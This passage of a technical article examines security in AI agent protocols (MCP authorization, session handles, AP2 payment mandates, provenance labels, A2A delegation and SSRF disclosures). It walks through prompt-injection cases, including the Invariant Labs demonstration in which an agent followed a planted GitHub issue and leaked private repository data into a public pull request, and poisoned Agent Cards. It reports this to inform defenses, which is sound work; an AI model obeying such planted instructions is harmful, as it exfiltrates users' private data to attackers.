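| March 2025 | A common OAuth login with PKCE, a safeguard for login codes | A stranger calls a private server or redeems a stolen login code |
| June 2025 | Tokens for one named server | One server reuses a user's token at another |
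| July 2026 | Checks on which authorization server replied | A malicious authorization server obtains a code or token that an honest one issued |

The March 2025 Model Context Protocol rules required a server that needs authorization to reject requests without it, which prompts the client to start a login. With PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the client generates a secret before the login and sends only a hash of it. The client must then present the secret itself to redeem the login code, so a thief can't use the code alone. Clients must now refuse to continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE.

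The June 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), required clients to name the server a token is for. Suppose a weather server and a calendar server both accept tokens from the same authorization server. If the tokens didn't name a recipient, the weather server's operator could present a user's token to the calendar server and read the user's appointments. The calendar server must reject a token that names the weather server. This protection requires the authorization server to write the name into the token, which not all authorization servers support. Clients must send the name anyway, and each MCP server must find some way to verify that it is the intended recipient.

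The July 2026 checks address *mix-up attacks*, in which a client confuses two authorization servers and sends one of them a code that came from the other. According to Model Context Protocol, these are more common in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically connects to many servers. Lauber (2026) proposed the remedy in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. Before the login, the client records which authorization server it expects to respond. It then compares this with the issuer's name in the response and stops if the two differ. If the name is missing, the client stops if the expected server had announced that it would include one, and otherwise proceeds.

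That exception leaves some users exposed. In a mix-up, the client expects a reply from the attacker's authorization server, so it relies on that server's announcement, which the attacker can omit. The client will then notice the switch only if the honest authorization server includes its own name in the response. This is still only a recommendation, though the maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later revision.

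The July revision also covers the credentials a client receives when it registers with an authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must store these separately for each server and never use one server's credentials with another. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the revision's fixes as "non-negotiable requirements". That is accurate for most of the checks clients must now make, but less so for authorization servers, which can still leave out their names.

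Authorization remains optional, and the OAuth rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the network. A local stdio server SHOULD take its credentials from its environment instead. The credential is often a key that the user created by hand, and the key's limits depend entirely on the service that issued it.

### Two confused deputies in the official guidance

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers often act as go-betweens for another company's service, and the protocol's security guidance describes two ways such a server can accidentally misuse authority.

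One problem is *token passthrough*. An MCP server for a calendar might accept any token a client sends and forward it to the calendar company without checking that it was issued for this server. The company answers because the token is valid, but it may log the request under the wrong program, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its own clients apart. Limits on the number or type of requests can also fail if they depend on knowing who is calling. Someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay to steal data.

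MCP forbids a server to accept a token that was not meant for it or to pass the client's token on to another service. If the server needs to call the calendar company, it has to obtain a separate token from that company's authorization server. This keeps the client's access to the server separate from the server's access to the calendar company, but it can leave the server holding calendar tokens for all its users, which makes it a more valuable target.

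In the other case, a proxy server uses a single identity for all its clients. Its developer registers it once with an outside service, because some services do not let new programs register automatically. After the user first agrees, the service may store a cookie in the browser and skip the question next time. The cookie records consent to the proxy without identifying which client the user agreed to. If an attacker registers their own client with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link, the service may treat the earlier consent as covering that client too. The attacker can then reach the user's account through the proxy.

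The rule against this attack requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each client before sending the user to the outside service. The consent page MUST name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the login code. A tester can check these requirements, so a proxy that skips them has an implementation flaw. The July 2026 revision also deprecated the automatic registration that the attack uses. The preferred replacement identifies each client by the address of a web page where its developer publishes the client's details. Attackers can publish these pages too, so the proxy still needs to ask the user about each client.

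Both rules stop a program from using a token or consent meant for another program. They would not have prevented the overwritten contract, because each program used the correct token and the confused deputy was the host.

### From sessions to handles

Until July 2026, a server could also recognise a caller by its session identifier. The official guidance said servers MUST NOT use sessions to authenticate anyone, but the official Python kit came close to doing so. According to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the kit's session manager routed requests by the identifier alone and did not check that the logged-in user had started the session. Any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

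Alexander, who wrote the proposal to remove sessions, gives mostly practical reasons. Nobody had defined how long a session lasts. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they ran. A shopping basket stored in a session could therefore disappear before the next call or turn up in an unrelated conversation. A session also held only one of each thing, so several agents shopping for the same order could not share a basket while using separate browsers.

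Removing sessions seems to have broken little. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, classified by a language model, 90.0% never referred to the session identifier in their own code. Only 2.5% used it to store application data such as shopping baskets, and 0.5% tied login data to it.

A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a *handle*, an identifier that the model copies from one call to the next. One tool creates a basket and returns its handle. The model then includes the handle when it adds shoes:

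```json
{"name": "add_item",
 "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3",
               "sku": "shoes"}}
```

The model can keep several baskets separate, share one with another agent, or return to one in a saved conversation. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that a handle works better than hidden session data because the model can see it.

Other people may also see the handle, because handles end up in chat logs, prompts for other agents and text that users copy and paste. If the server lets anyone who presents `bsk_a1b2c3` use the basket, everyone who has seen the handle has access. Alexander recommends treating the handle as a name rather than a key, with the server checking on every call whether the user identified by the token may use that basket. Google Docs works in much the same way. A document's address can appear in a browser's history without giving strangers access, because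 Google checks a list of permitted people.

A server with no login can't check who is calling, so anyone who has a handle can use it. Alexander advises generating handles from at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and making them expire. The randomness makes guessing a handle hopeless, but it doesn't protect against someone who copies one from a chat.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that an attacker can use prompt injection to plant or read a handle, which then works as a valid credential. This is true of servers that grant access to anyone who has the handle. If the server also checks the caller's identity, a stranger gains nothing from the handle alone. But the check cannot protect users from their own agents. If a user has two shopping baskets, a planted instruction could lead the model to pay for the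 wrong one, and the server would accept either handle because both baskets belong to the user.

Alexander's advice on handles is not binding, because MCP has no formal concept of a handle. The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text in results and arguments. Servers have a general duty to control access, which arguably covers the identity check, but nothing in the protocol identifies which fields a shared test suite should test. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could mark those fields.

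### State that passes through the client

A server that pauses a call to ask the user a question needs to keep track of where it stopped. It can send that state to the client in a field called `requestState`, which the client returns unchanged with the user's answer. Any copy of the server can then finish the call without a shared database.

In an example from the announcement of the July release candidate, a server asks "Delete 3 files?" and attaches a string that looks random. The string is a standard text encoding of a step number and three file names, which anyone can decode and change. A server that accepted the returned string without checking it could delete files other than the ones it had asked about.

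The final rules are stricter than the example, which is only an illustration. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to treat returned state as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects access or what the server does, the server MUST protect it against alteration and reject any state that fails the check. One common method is to attach a fingerprint that only someone with the server's secret key can compute. The server SHOULD also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a description of the original request in the protected text. A client could still return the same state twice before it expires, so a server that redeems vouchers, for instance, must keep its own record of which ones it has already accepted.

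The internet security company Akamai examined these changes before the final release. Its analysis, *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, 2026), credits the revision with eliminating protocol session hijacking but warns that predictable identifiers or unchecked state could let one user take over another's unfinished work or reach another customer's data. Clients can also attach extra, unsigned fields to a request. A server that trusted a field describing the caller as an administrator would let any client that added the field use the server's authority.

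Akamai's main criticism is that critical security boundaries are now "entirely up to the developers". Zavodchik made the same point in SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026). Alexander answers that handles expose more text than session identifiers did but do not create a new type of vulnerability, since on some servers anyone with a session identifier could already misuse it.

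The two accounts largely agree on what a careful server should do. "Entirely" overstates the change, because developers already had to protect sessions, and the rules on returned state are mandatory. But Akamai, which sells protection for such systems, has a point about where mistakes will occur. The maintainers could have fixed the Python kit's session check once for every server built on it, but handles are part of each tool's design, so every developer has to get the check right.

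### Authority for one task

Even when every server follows these rules, the user grants permission for a type of action on a server, not for a particular task. MCP lets a server use a call's arguments to decide which permissions the call needs, so a file server could require a separate permission for each folder. That would limit the damage in the contract example, but a planted instruction could still misuse any folder the user had opened for another purpose.

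Payment companies have gone further, because a merchant needs to know whether a customer agreed to a purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide signed evidence of this. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work roughly like this:

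1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a *trusted surface* shows them to the user. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved.
2. The user approves the conditions, which become signed documents called *open mandates*. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the price falls, the merchant signs a final checkout that lists the items and the price.
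4. The agent signs two *closed mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout.
5. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate. Each verifies the signatures and tests the purchase against the user's conditions.

The hash ties both approvals to the same basket:

hash in purchase mandate = hash in payment mandate = hash(merchant's checkout).

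If the user is present, the process is simpler, because the user sees and approves the final checkout directly.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires these checks to run in deterministic code. If a misleading web page led the agent to attempt to pay $140 for the shoes, the checks would block the purchase because it exceeds the $100 limit. An ordinary token with permission to make purchases would let the payment through.

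The agent still writes the conditions. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that product listings, tool results and messages from other agents influence a mandate before anyone signs it. A misleading listing could lead the agent to draft conditions that are too broad, or to choose a bad product that meets them. Every signature would be valid, but the user would still get the wrong thing. The study catalogues 48 threats and rates eight high in at least one way of deploying AP2. The researchers found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. These demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks are feasible, but they cannot show how often the attacks would succeed against a finished product.

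*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the first version, whose signatures confirmed that a mandate was genuine but not that the information behind it was trustworthy. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent and defences against the reuse of old mandates. One of its rules forbids a shopping agent from using the same open mandate for several different checkouts. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but AP2 treats the agent as untrusted, so the merchant and the payment companies also need to track which mandates have already led to a purchase.

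AP2 is on its way to becoming an industry standard. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, which develops open standards for logging in. The alliance's announcement came on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Two working groups will develop standards for agents' logins and payments, and Mastercard has contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping by agents, supports AP2 mandates as an extension that is active only when both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support (UCP, 2026). In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was still developing a way to show the companies involved in a payment what the customer had authorized.

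Purchases are unusually well suited to this approach because code can easily compare prices, merchants and lists of items. A request to "tidy up my inbox" has no such fields. Someone would first have to turn it into conditions, such as which folders the agent may change and whether it may delete anything, and the user would have to check them before the agent started work. MCP's authorization rules provide no way to express such conditions.

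## Tool results that do not say where their content came from

An access token identifies the account behind a tool call, but nothing similar identifies who wrote the text the tool returns. When a server returns a bug report from a public tracker, the server's operator can look up whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it, but MCP has no standard field for passing that information to the host.

### What a tool result contains

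Under Model Context Protocol's schema, a result from an issue tracker could look like this:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{
   "type": "text",
   "text": "Issue 12: Export fails on large files"}],
 "isError": false,
 "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo":
   {"name": "tracker", "version": "1.0.0"}}}
```

Few of the available fields have anything to do with origin.

| Field | What it holds | What it reveals about origin |
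|---|---|---|
| `content` | Text, images, audio, links or embedded files | An address for links and files, nothing for plain text |
| `annotations` on a content item | Intended audience, priority and date of last change | At most a date |
| `structuredContent` | Data in a format the server's developer chooses | An author, if the developer included one |
| `resultType` and `isError` | Whether the call finished or failed | Nothing |
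| `_meta` | The server's unverified name and version, plus any extra keys | The server, but not the author |

The audience annotation uses the values "user" and "assistant" to indicate who should receive the content. It is easy to mistake for provenance, but a server can mark a stranger's bug report as important and meant for the model without recording who wrote it.

Developers can work around the gap, but not in a way that works with every host. A server could write the author's name into the text, but an attacker could type a false name there too. A separate `author` field in the structured data is safer, but another tracker's developer might call it `reporter`, and the field would still not show whether that person works for the company. Servers can also add their own keys to `_meta`, which the maintainers recommend for trying out new labels, but an off-the-shelf client will ignore any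 key it wasn't programmed to read.

The host can identify which connection delivered a result. That may be enough for a calculator, because the server's operator also produced the answer. But servers for mail, web pages, shared documents and issue trackers mostly relay what other people wrote. A user can reasonably trust GitHub to deliver a bug report accurately without having any reason to trust the report's contents.

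Even a good author field would not always show where text came from. If a colleague pastes a customer's email into a bug report, the tracker will record the colleague as the author. The operator can vouch for the account that posted the text, but not for where the colleague got it.

### An issue tracker, a private repository and a mail server

Suppose a software developer's agent is connected to three servers. One reads *issues*, the bug reports and requests that anyone can file on the project's public tracker. Another reads the company's private code, and the third sends email. The developer asks the agent to summarize the new issues. One issue, filed by a stranger, contains an instruction to email the private code to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

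All the servers worked correctly. The tracker returned the issue as the stranger had written it, the repository server gave the code to an account with permission to read it, and the mail server received a properly authorized request. Only the host handled all three steps, and it would need to know several things to refuse the last one.

| What the host needs to know | Who can supply it | Standard MCP field |
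|---|---|---|
| A stranger wrote the issue | The tracker's operator | None |
| The code is private, and who may read it | The repository's operator | None |
| The mail tool can reach outsiders | The mail server's developer | An optional label on the tool |
| Who will receive the message | The host, from the call's arguments | The arguments |
| The issue was in the context window when the model proposed the message | The host, from its own records | None needed |

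The host cannot establish that the issue *caused* the call, only that the model had read it. With the facts in the table, ordinary code could still apply this rule:

block the message if (an outsider's text is in the context window) and (private code is in the context window) and (the recipient may not read that code).

A rule that blocked all private code from leaving the company would be simpler because it could ignore authorship, but it would also stop the developer from sending code to a contractor. If the context window contains nothing from outsiders, the host has less reason to doubt that the developer wants to send the code, and it could send the message without asking. Without provenance, the host has to treat the message to the contractor the same way as the stranger's, by blocking both, asking about both or sending both.

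### The GitHub disclosure of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated a very similar leak in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The server had access to a user's whole account, which contained a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories.

The researchers filed an ordinary-looking issue with a hidden purpose on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's files. Anyone could read the pull request because the game's repository was public. It included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

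Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub's server carried out the agent's requests using the user's own permissions, and no tool definition was malicious. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural and wrote that GitHub could not fix it by changing only its server.

The demonstration, which used repositories set up for the purpose, shows that the leak was possible with a leading model of the time, but not how often the attack would work. Invariant Labs wrote that the attack affects any agent using the server, whatever the model, although its post describes only one model. The company sells the monitoring products it recommends. Its more specific advice was to give the agent access only to the repositories it needs and to limit each session to one repository. That limit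 would have stopped this leak, because the agent had to move from the public repository to a private one. It would also hinder anyone whose work spans several repositories, and it would not stop an agent from emailing code from the one repository it was allowed to use.

Over the following months GitHub made several changes to its server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. In December, GitHub (2025) added three more features:

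- The server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default.
- An optional "Lockdown mode" withholds content in public repositories from people without push access, the right to change a project's files directly.
- Users can load individual tools instead of whole groups. GitHub presented this mainly as a way to save space in the context window.

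The December announcement does not mention Invariant Labs, so it is unclear how far the disclosure prompted these changes. The two defaults would probably not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary does not look like an access token and the planted issue used plain, visible sentences. Loading only read-only tools would have stopped it, because the agent could not have opened a pull request. Lockdown mode comes closest to supplying the missing provenance, because the server checks the author's standing before it returns the text. However, the tools GitHub lists for this mode read single issues, pull requests and their comments, and do not include the tool for listing issues, so the protection might have depended on which tool the agent used.

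GitHub's implementation of lockdown mode also had a flaw. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*, when several people shared one HTTP server, lockdown mode looked up authors' permissions with the credentials of whoever had logged in first. MCP makes filtering by author optional for servers.

Invariant Labs mentions a vulnerability to similar leaks that Legit Security reported in GitLab Duo, the AI assistant of a rival code-hosting service. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes another demonstration, in which researchers used the description of a Google Calendar event to attack an agent that could also run code on the user's computer.

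### The lethal trifecta

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on the disclosure, Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. An attacker needs all three because the instructions have to reach the model, the model has to have access to something worth stealing, and the stolen data has to reach the attacker.

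In the developer's case, each server supplies one.

| Connection | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, reading only | No | Yes | No |
| Private repository, reading only | Yes | No | No |
| Mail, sending only | No | No | Yes |
| All three together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who examined these servers separately could approve every one of them. The danger comes from the union of their capabilities:

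capabilities of the session = capabilities of tool 1 ∪ capabilities of tool 2 ∪ … ∪ capabilities of tool *n*.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers accept this reasoning. In the same March 2026 post, they call risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". Their example is an email search tool, which can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent can do. They add that a single planted instruction could cause a leak from an agent with unrestricted command-line access, with or without MCP. On this account, MCP contributes by making the combination easy to assemble, because users routinely connect several servers.

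Some servers have all three capabilities on their own. GitHub's server can read private code, read strangers' issues and publish pull requests. A mail server that can both send mail and read the inbox also has all three. The number of servers is therefore a poor guide to risk, so a host would need to know what each tool can do.

Disconnecting any one of the three servers would prevent the developer's leak. If the task is only to summarise issues, the agent loses little without the mail server. But answering customers' bug reports by mail after checking the code requires all three capabilities, so the agent couldn't complete that task with a server disconnected.

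Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCPHunt*, a benchmark for agents with several MCP servers, that an agent can spread credentials simply by doing its work faithfully, because permissions that are harmless separately combine into a path for the data. For instance, an agent that copies a configuration file into a shared report might also copy the password in it. The trifecta also covers only theft, so it misses a stranger who wants the agent to delete the code and doesn't need a way to get data out.

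### SEP-1913: labels for results and requests

A host can use the trifecta only if it can detect when private data and outsiders' text have entered a session. SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, would give servers a standard way to report this. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal after running into gaps while using MCP in their own products. The new labels would describe the data in a particular result, whereas the existing annotations describe a tool before the agent calls it.

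The first version dates from November 2025. A summary by SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, the account of GitHub's Sam Morrow, lists five labels for results:

- `sensitiveHint` grades how sensitive the data is, as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint`, a name borrowed from the existing tool annotation, marks data from outside parties.
- `maliciousActivityHint` marks signs of an attack.
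- `attribution` identifies where the data came from.

The client would combine these labels over the whole session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false label stays true once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. In symbols, after each new result:

sensitivity of session = max(previous sensitivity, sensitivity of result)

private = previously private OR result private

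attribution = previous attribution ∪ attribution of result.

The client would attach the combined labels to later requests, so that a server could take them into account as well. In the developer's case, the labels would build up like this:

| Step | Labels on the result | Labels on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the stranger's issue | Outside data, from the stranger | Outside data, from the stranger |
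| The agent reads the private code | Private, high sensitivity, from the company | Outside data, private, high sensitivity, from both |
| The model proposes the message | No result yet | The request carries all of the above |

The host could now stop the message by blocking tools that reach outside parties once a session has accessed private data, a rule the maintainers mention as a possible use of annotations. Code would apply the rule, so the model would not have to recognise the attack. SEP-1913 would only standardise the labels, so each host would still have to decide what to block, perhaps using information-flow control, which labels data and limits where it can go.

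The labels on requests would reveal to the operator of every server the agent calls that the session has handled private or highly sensitive data, and possibly where that data came from. A host could omit the labels when calling a server it does not trust, but then that server could not help with enforcement.

SEP-1913 has made slow progress. The maintainers' March post and the charter of Model Context Protocol's annotations group both list it as a draft. The group can recommend proposals but not adopt them, and it had not decided whether annotations belong on results. The July 2026 revision came out without SEP-1913's labels, and the protocol's schema does not include them as fields in a tool call or its result.

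The design is not settled either. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 offered the project a Python library for the labels and a demonstration medical server with eight labelled tools. The library's labels include categories such as health records, financial data and credentials, as well as where data is going and how severe an action's outcome is. None of these appear in Morrow's summary. The contribution was still waiting for approval in April 2026. A host developer who wanted to support SEP-1913 today would have to guess which labels will be kept.

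### When the server lies

A hostile server could label stolen instructions as the company's own text, or describe private data as public. MCP cannot check either claim, so SEP-1913 has the same weakness as the existing tool annotations.

Labels on tool results could prevent a large class of attacks even if they did nothing about malicious servers. In the GitHub case, an attacker wrote the text, but the server was honest, so truthful labels would have given the host the information it lacked about where the text came from. The same is true of mail providers, document stores and public trackers, which relay strangers' text but don't want to help attackers.

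As with tool annotations, a host can let any server add restrictions through its labels, but let only servers that its user or administrator trusts remove them. An unknown server could still mark everything as highly sensitive, which would block the user's ordinary messages for the rest of the session. This would be annoying, but the user could fix it by disconnecting the server.

Missing labels are a bigger practical problem. A cautious host would treat an unlabelled result as both private and written by an outsider. Until most servers use the labels, the host would treat nearly every result this way, and users would face constant prompts. If the host instead assumed that unlabelled text was safe, a malicious server could avoid all restrictions by leaving the labels out.

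### When one result has several authors

A search for "export" might return ten issues by ten people, some from public repositories and some from private ones. SEP-1913 allows a separate label for each item. GitHub helped write the proposal, but the labels it already attaches to its own server's results do not cover each item separately.

GitHub added its labels for issues, searches and files in May 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the public documentation of the code that defines them. Each label has two parts. *Integrity* is "trusted" or "untrusted", and *confidentiality* is "public" or "private". The stranger's issue would have this one:

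```json
{"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public"}
```

The server derives the label from GitHub's information about the type of content. Issues are always untrusted because outsiders can write them. Files in a public repository are untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them, but files in a private repository count as trusted because only collaborators can change them. Later versions cover more cases. For example, they label logs from automated builds as untrusted because the logs repeat text from outside sources, and they label draft releases as private even when the repository is public.

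These rules are simple enough for ordinary code to apply, but they depend more on where text appears than on who wrote it. For example, under them an issue written by the company's chief engineer is untrusted, while a file in a private repository is trusted even if an employee copied it from a website.

A search result gets a single label covering all its items. The result is always marked untrusted, and it is marked private if any matching repository is private. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, this is because items in the agent's context can be "copied anywhere together". If one item were labelled public, the host could release text that the model had mixed with private data.

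That argument holds after the model has read the result. Before then, separate labels are more useful, because the host can drop some items and pass on the rest. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that does this for GitHub's automated agents, sorting content into five levels by the author's standing and whether a maintainer has approved it. Merged code is at the top and content from blocked users is at the bottom. The project's maintainers choose the lowest level the agent may see, and code removes everything below it. A maintainer can also promote a stranger's issue by adding a label or a thumbs-up.

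Setting the level to "approved" would have kept the stranger's issue from reaching the developer's agent. It would also have blocked genuine bug reports from new users, at least until a maintainer had looked at them, and projects often put an agent on their tracker to read such reports. For that purpose, GitHub Next suggests a lower level, which admits ordinary contributors but still excludes people with no history on the site. GitHub Next also acknowledges that an attacker with a maintainer's account would pass the filter, and that the system tracks private data but cannot yet stop it from leaking between repositories.

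An email thread also often arrives as a single string containing text by several authors, with earlier messages quoted below the latest one. MCP attaches annotations to whole content items, so the server would have to split the thread into separate items or give all of it the label of its least trustworthy author.

### When the model rewrites the text

The model rarely passes text on unchanged. It might summarise the stranger's issue and the private code in one paragraph, using words that appear in neither. If the host had labelled only the original strings, it would find no match in the outgoing message, and private information would be sent out unlabelled.

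SEP-1913's propagation rules avoid this because they apply to the session. The session stays labeled private even if the model completely rewrites the code, and the request to send mail carries that label. Microsoft recommends the same caution in its account of information-flow control. Anything influenced by an untrusted input stays untrusted, and only people who could read both of two documents can read a summary of them.

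The drawback is that labels also restrict unrelated work. Suppose the developer reads the private code in the morning and in the afternoon asks the same agent to send a restaurant booking to a friend. The session is still labeled private, so the host blocks the message or asks for approval. The developer could start a new session for each task, but that clears the agent's memory of earlier work along with the labels. Training models to give less weight to instructions from tools could reduce the number of attacks that get this far, but it would not help the host decide which messages are safe to send.

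Labels are also easy to lose when the session ends. If the agent saves its summary in a shared document, the label survives only if the document server stores it and returns it with the text. Under SEP-1913, the server would receive the label with the save request. If the server ignores it, the next agent to open the document will receive the stranger's words and the company's secrets as if a trusted employee had written them.

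## Requests passed from one agent or server to another

An agent that reads a stranger's bug report can at least record which server delivered it. If the agent then passes the work to a second agent, it doesn't pass on that record. The second agent can identify which agent sent the request, but not who first made it.

### How an instruction loses its origin

In an example from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity systems for agents, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's checkout has become slow, and to fix it if that is safe (*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, 2026). This first agent, the *orchestrator*, passes the problem to a specialist agent, which uses an MCP server that can restart the shop's services.

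Now suppose the orchestrator has also read a customer complaint containing a planted instruction to restart the payment service. Its model writes a new request in its own words, and the specialist receives a message with these fields, among others:

```json
{"role": "ROLE_USER",
 "parts": [{"text": "Restart payments-api in production."}]}
```

Either the engineer's wishes or the customer's instruction could have led to this message. `ROLE_USER` does not distinguish the two cases, because it marks the side that sends the request, even when that side is another agent. The orchestrator's credential is valid in both cases. The MCP server is one step further away and may receive only the specialist's credential. The orchestrator is the confused deputy, and it is two steps from the program that restarts the service.

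The French report *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* describes an independent researcher's demonstration in which malicious instructions spread from one agent to another. According to the report, this happens because agents trust every other internal agent by default. A company that lets its agents accept each other's requests unchecked is therefore only as well protected as the agent that reads the most outside text.

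### What Agent2Agent checks

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An agent that accepts work publishes an *Agent Card*, a document with its name, address, skills and login requirements. Other agents can find the card at a fixed address on the agent's website or in a catalogue. They then send messages to the agent, which may open a *task* with an identifier and a status that both sides can follow.

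The A2A specification is stricter than MCP about logins, which MCP leaves optional, but it has little to offer on where a request began.

| Matter | Rule in A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encryption | MUST be used in production |
| The caller's credentials | The receiving agent MUST authenticate every request |
| The receiving agent's certificate | The caller SHOULD check it |
| Signature on an Agent Card | Providers MAY sign; callers SHOULD verify a signature before trusting the card |
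| What the caller may do | The receiving agent applies its own policy |
| Who first asked for the work | No standard field |

Signatures are thus optional on one side and only recommended on the other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide published by the protocol's host foundation, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". It cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions for the model that reads them, much like a poisoned tool definition. LevelBlue, another security company, has described how an agent could abuse its card to be given every available task.

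A caller that required the real provider's signature would detect the changed address. But an agent could sign a misleading description of itself. As Ghumare notes, the caller still has to decide whether the organisation behind the key should get the work.

In A2A, an agent that needs permission it lacks pauses its task in a state called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. If the caller is also an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task in the same way, so the request can travel up the chain until it reaches a person. In the example, the engineer would learn that the specialist wants to restart the payment service.

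The permission is much less clearly defined than the request for it. The current working draft, quoted by AGNTCY, leaves the permission's scope, format, duration and withdrawal to implementers. It forbids an agent to treat the pause itself as permission. It also forbids an agent to assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for that.

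Every agent along the chain could read a credential sent back through it, so the specification recommends delivering the credential directly to the agent that asked for it. Developers who do send it through the chain SHOULD tie it to that agent so that nobody else can use it.

Developers can add the missing identity themselves. A2A's 2025 guidance for companies allows the authenticated identity to represent the end user, the calling program or both. In a production system that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, an orchestrator sends an identity with each question to a remote specialist agent. But an agent from another company cannot interpret the added identity unless the two developers have agreed on it.

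### The disclosures of May to October 2026

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, combined this concern about delegation with a much older flaw in web software. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), a server fetches an address that someone else supplied without checking where it leads. A documentation server meant to read public web pages might instead contact a database inside the company's network. An outsider who cannot reach that database directly can then reach it through the server.

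Agents give outsiders a new way to supply the address, because a planted instruction can lead an agent to include that address in a tool call made with a valid login.

In May, Mohiuddin argued that MCP servers had this flaw for structural reasons. He predicted that, if he was right, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. In October, Mohiuddin reported that five organisations had fixed flaws of this type after hearing from him, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

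| Organisation | Server | The flaw and the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google | MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | It put no limits on redirects and did not check target addresses. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding. |
| JPMorgan Chase | Documentation search | One tool checked addresses against a list, but a second fetched any address it received. JPMorgan confirmed the finding and deployed a fix. |
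| Weaviate, a database company | Its module for Google services | Weaviate now restricts the module's connection settings to Google's own hosts. |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | France's open-data platform | The server fetched addresses that other parties had supplied. |
| The city of Tangerang, Indonesia | The city's MCP server | A flaw of the same type. |

Google's case is the best documented. Its public advisory, CVE-2026-14540, rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity and credits Mohiuddin. Several details of the other cases, including the medium severity of JPMorgan's flaw, come from Mohiuddin's own account. He also reported that five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

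The fixes needed no change to MCP or to any model. Before contacting an address, a server can check it against a list of permitted ones. The check has to happen when the server connects, because a domain name can point to a harmless address during an earlier check and to an internal one a moment later. It also has to cover redirects, in which a permitted site sends the server to another address. An operator can also restrict the server's network access, which works even if the developer forgot the check.

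### A structural fault or an old mistake?

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft that Mohiuddin filed in June and that gives his name as Syed, describes two assumptions behind the flaw. The host relies on the server to limit what its tools can do, and the server treats arguments as coming from an authorized host that has vetted them. Both assumptions are often wrong, so neither side checks arguments that a model wrote, possibly after reading an attacker's text.

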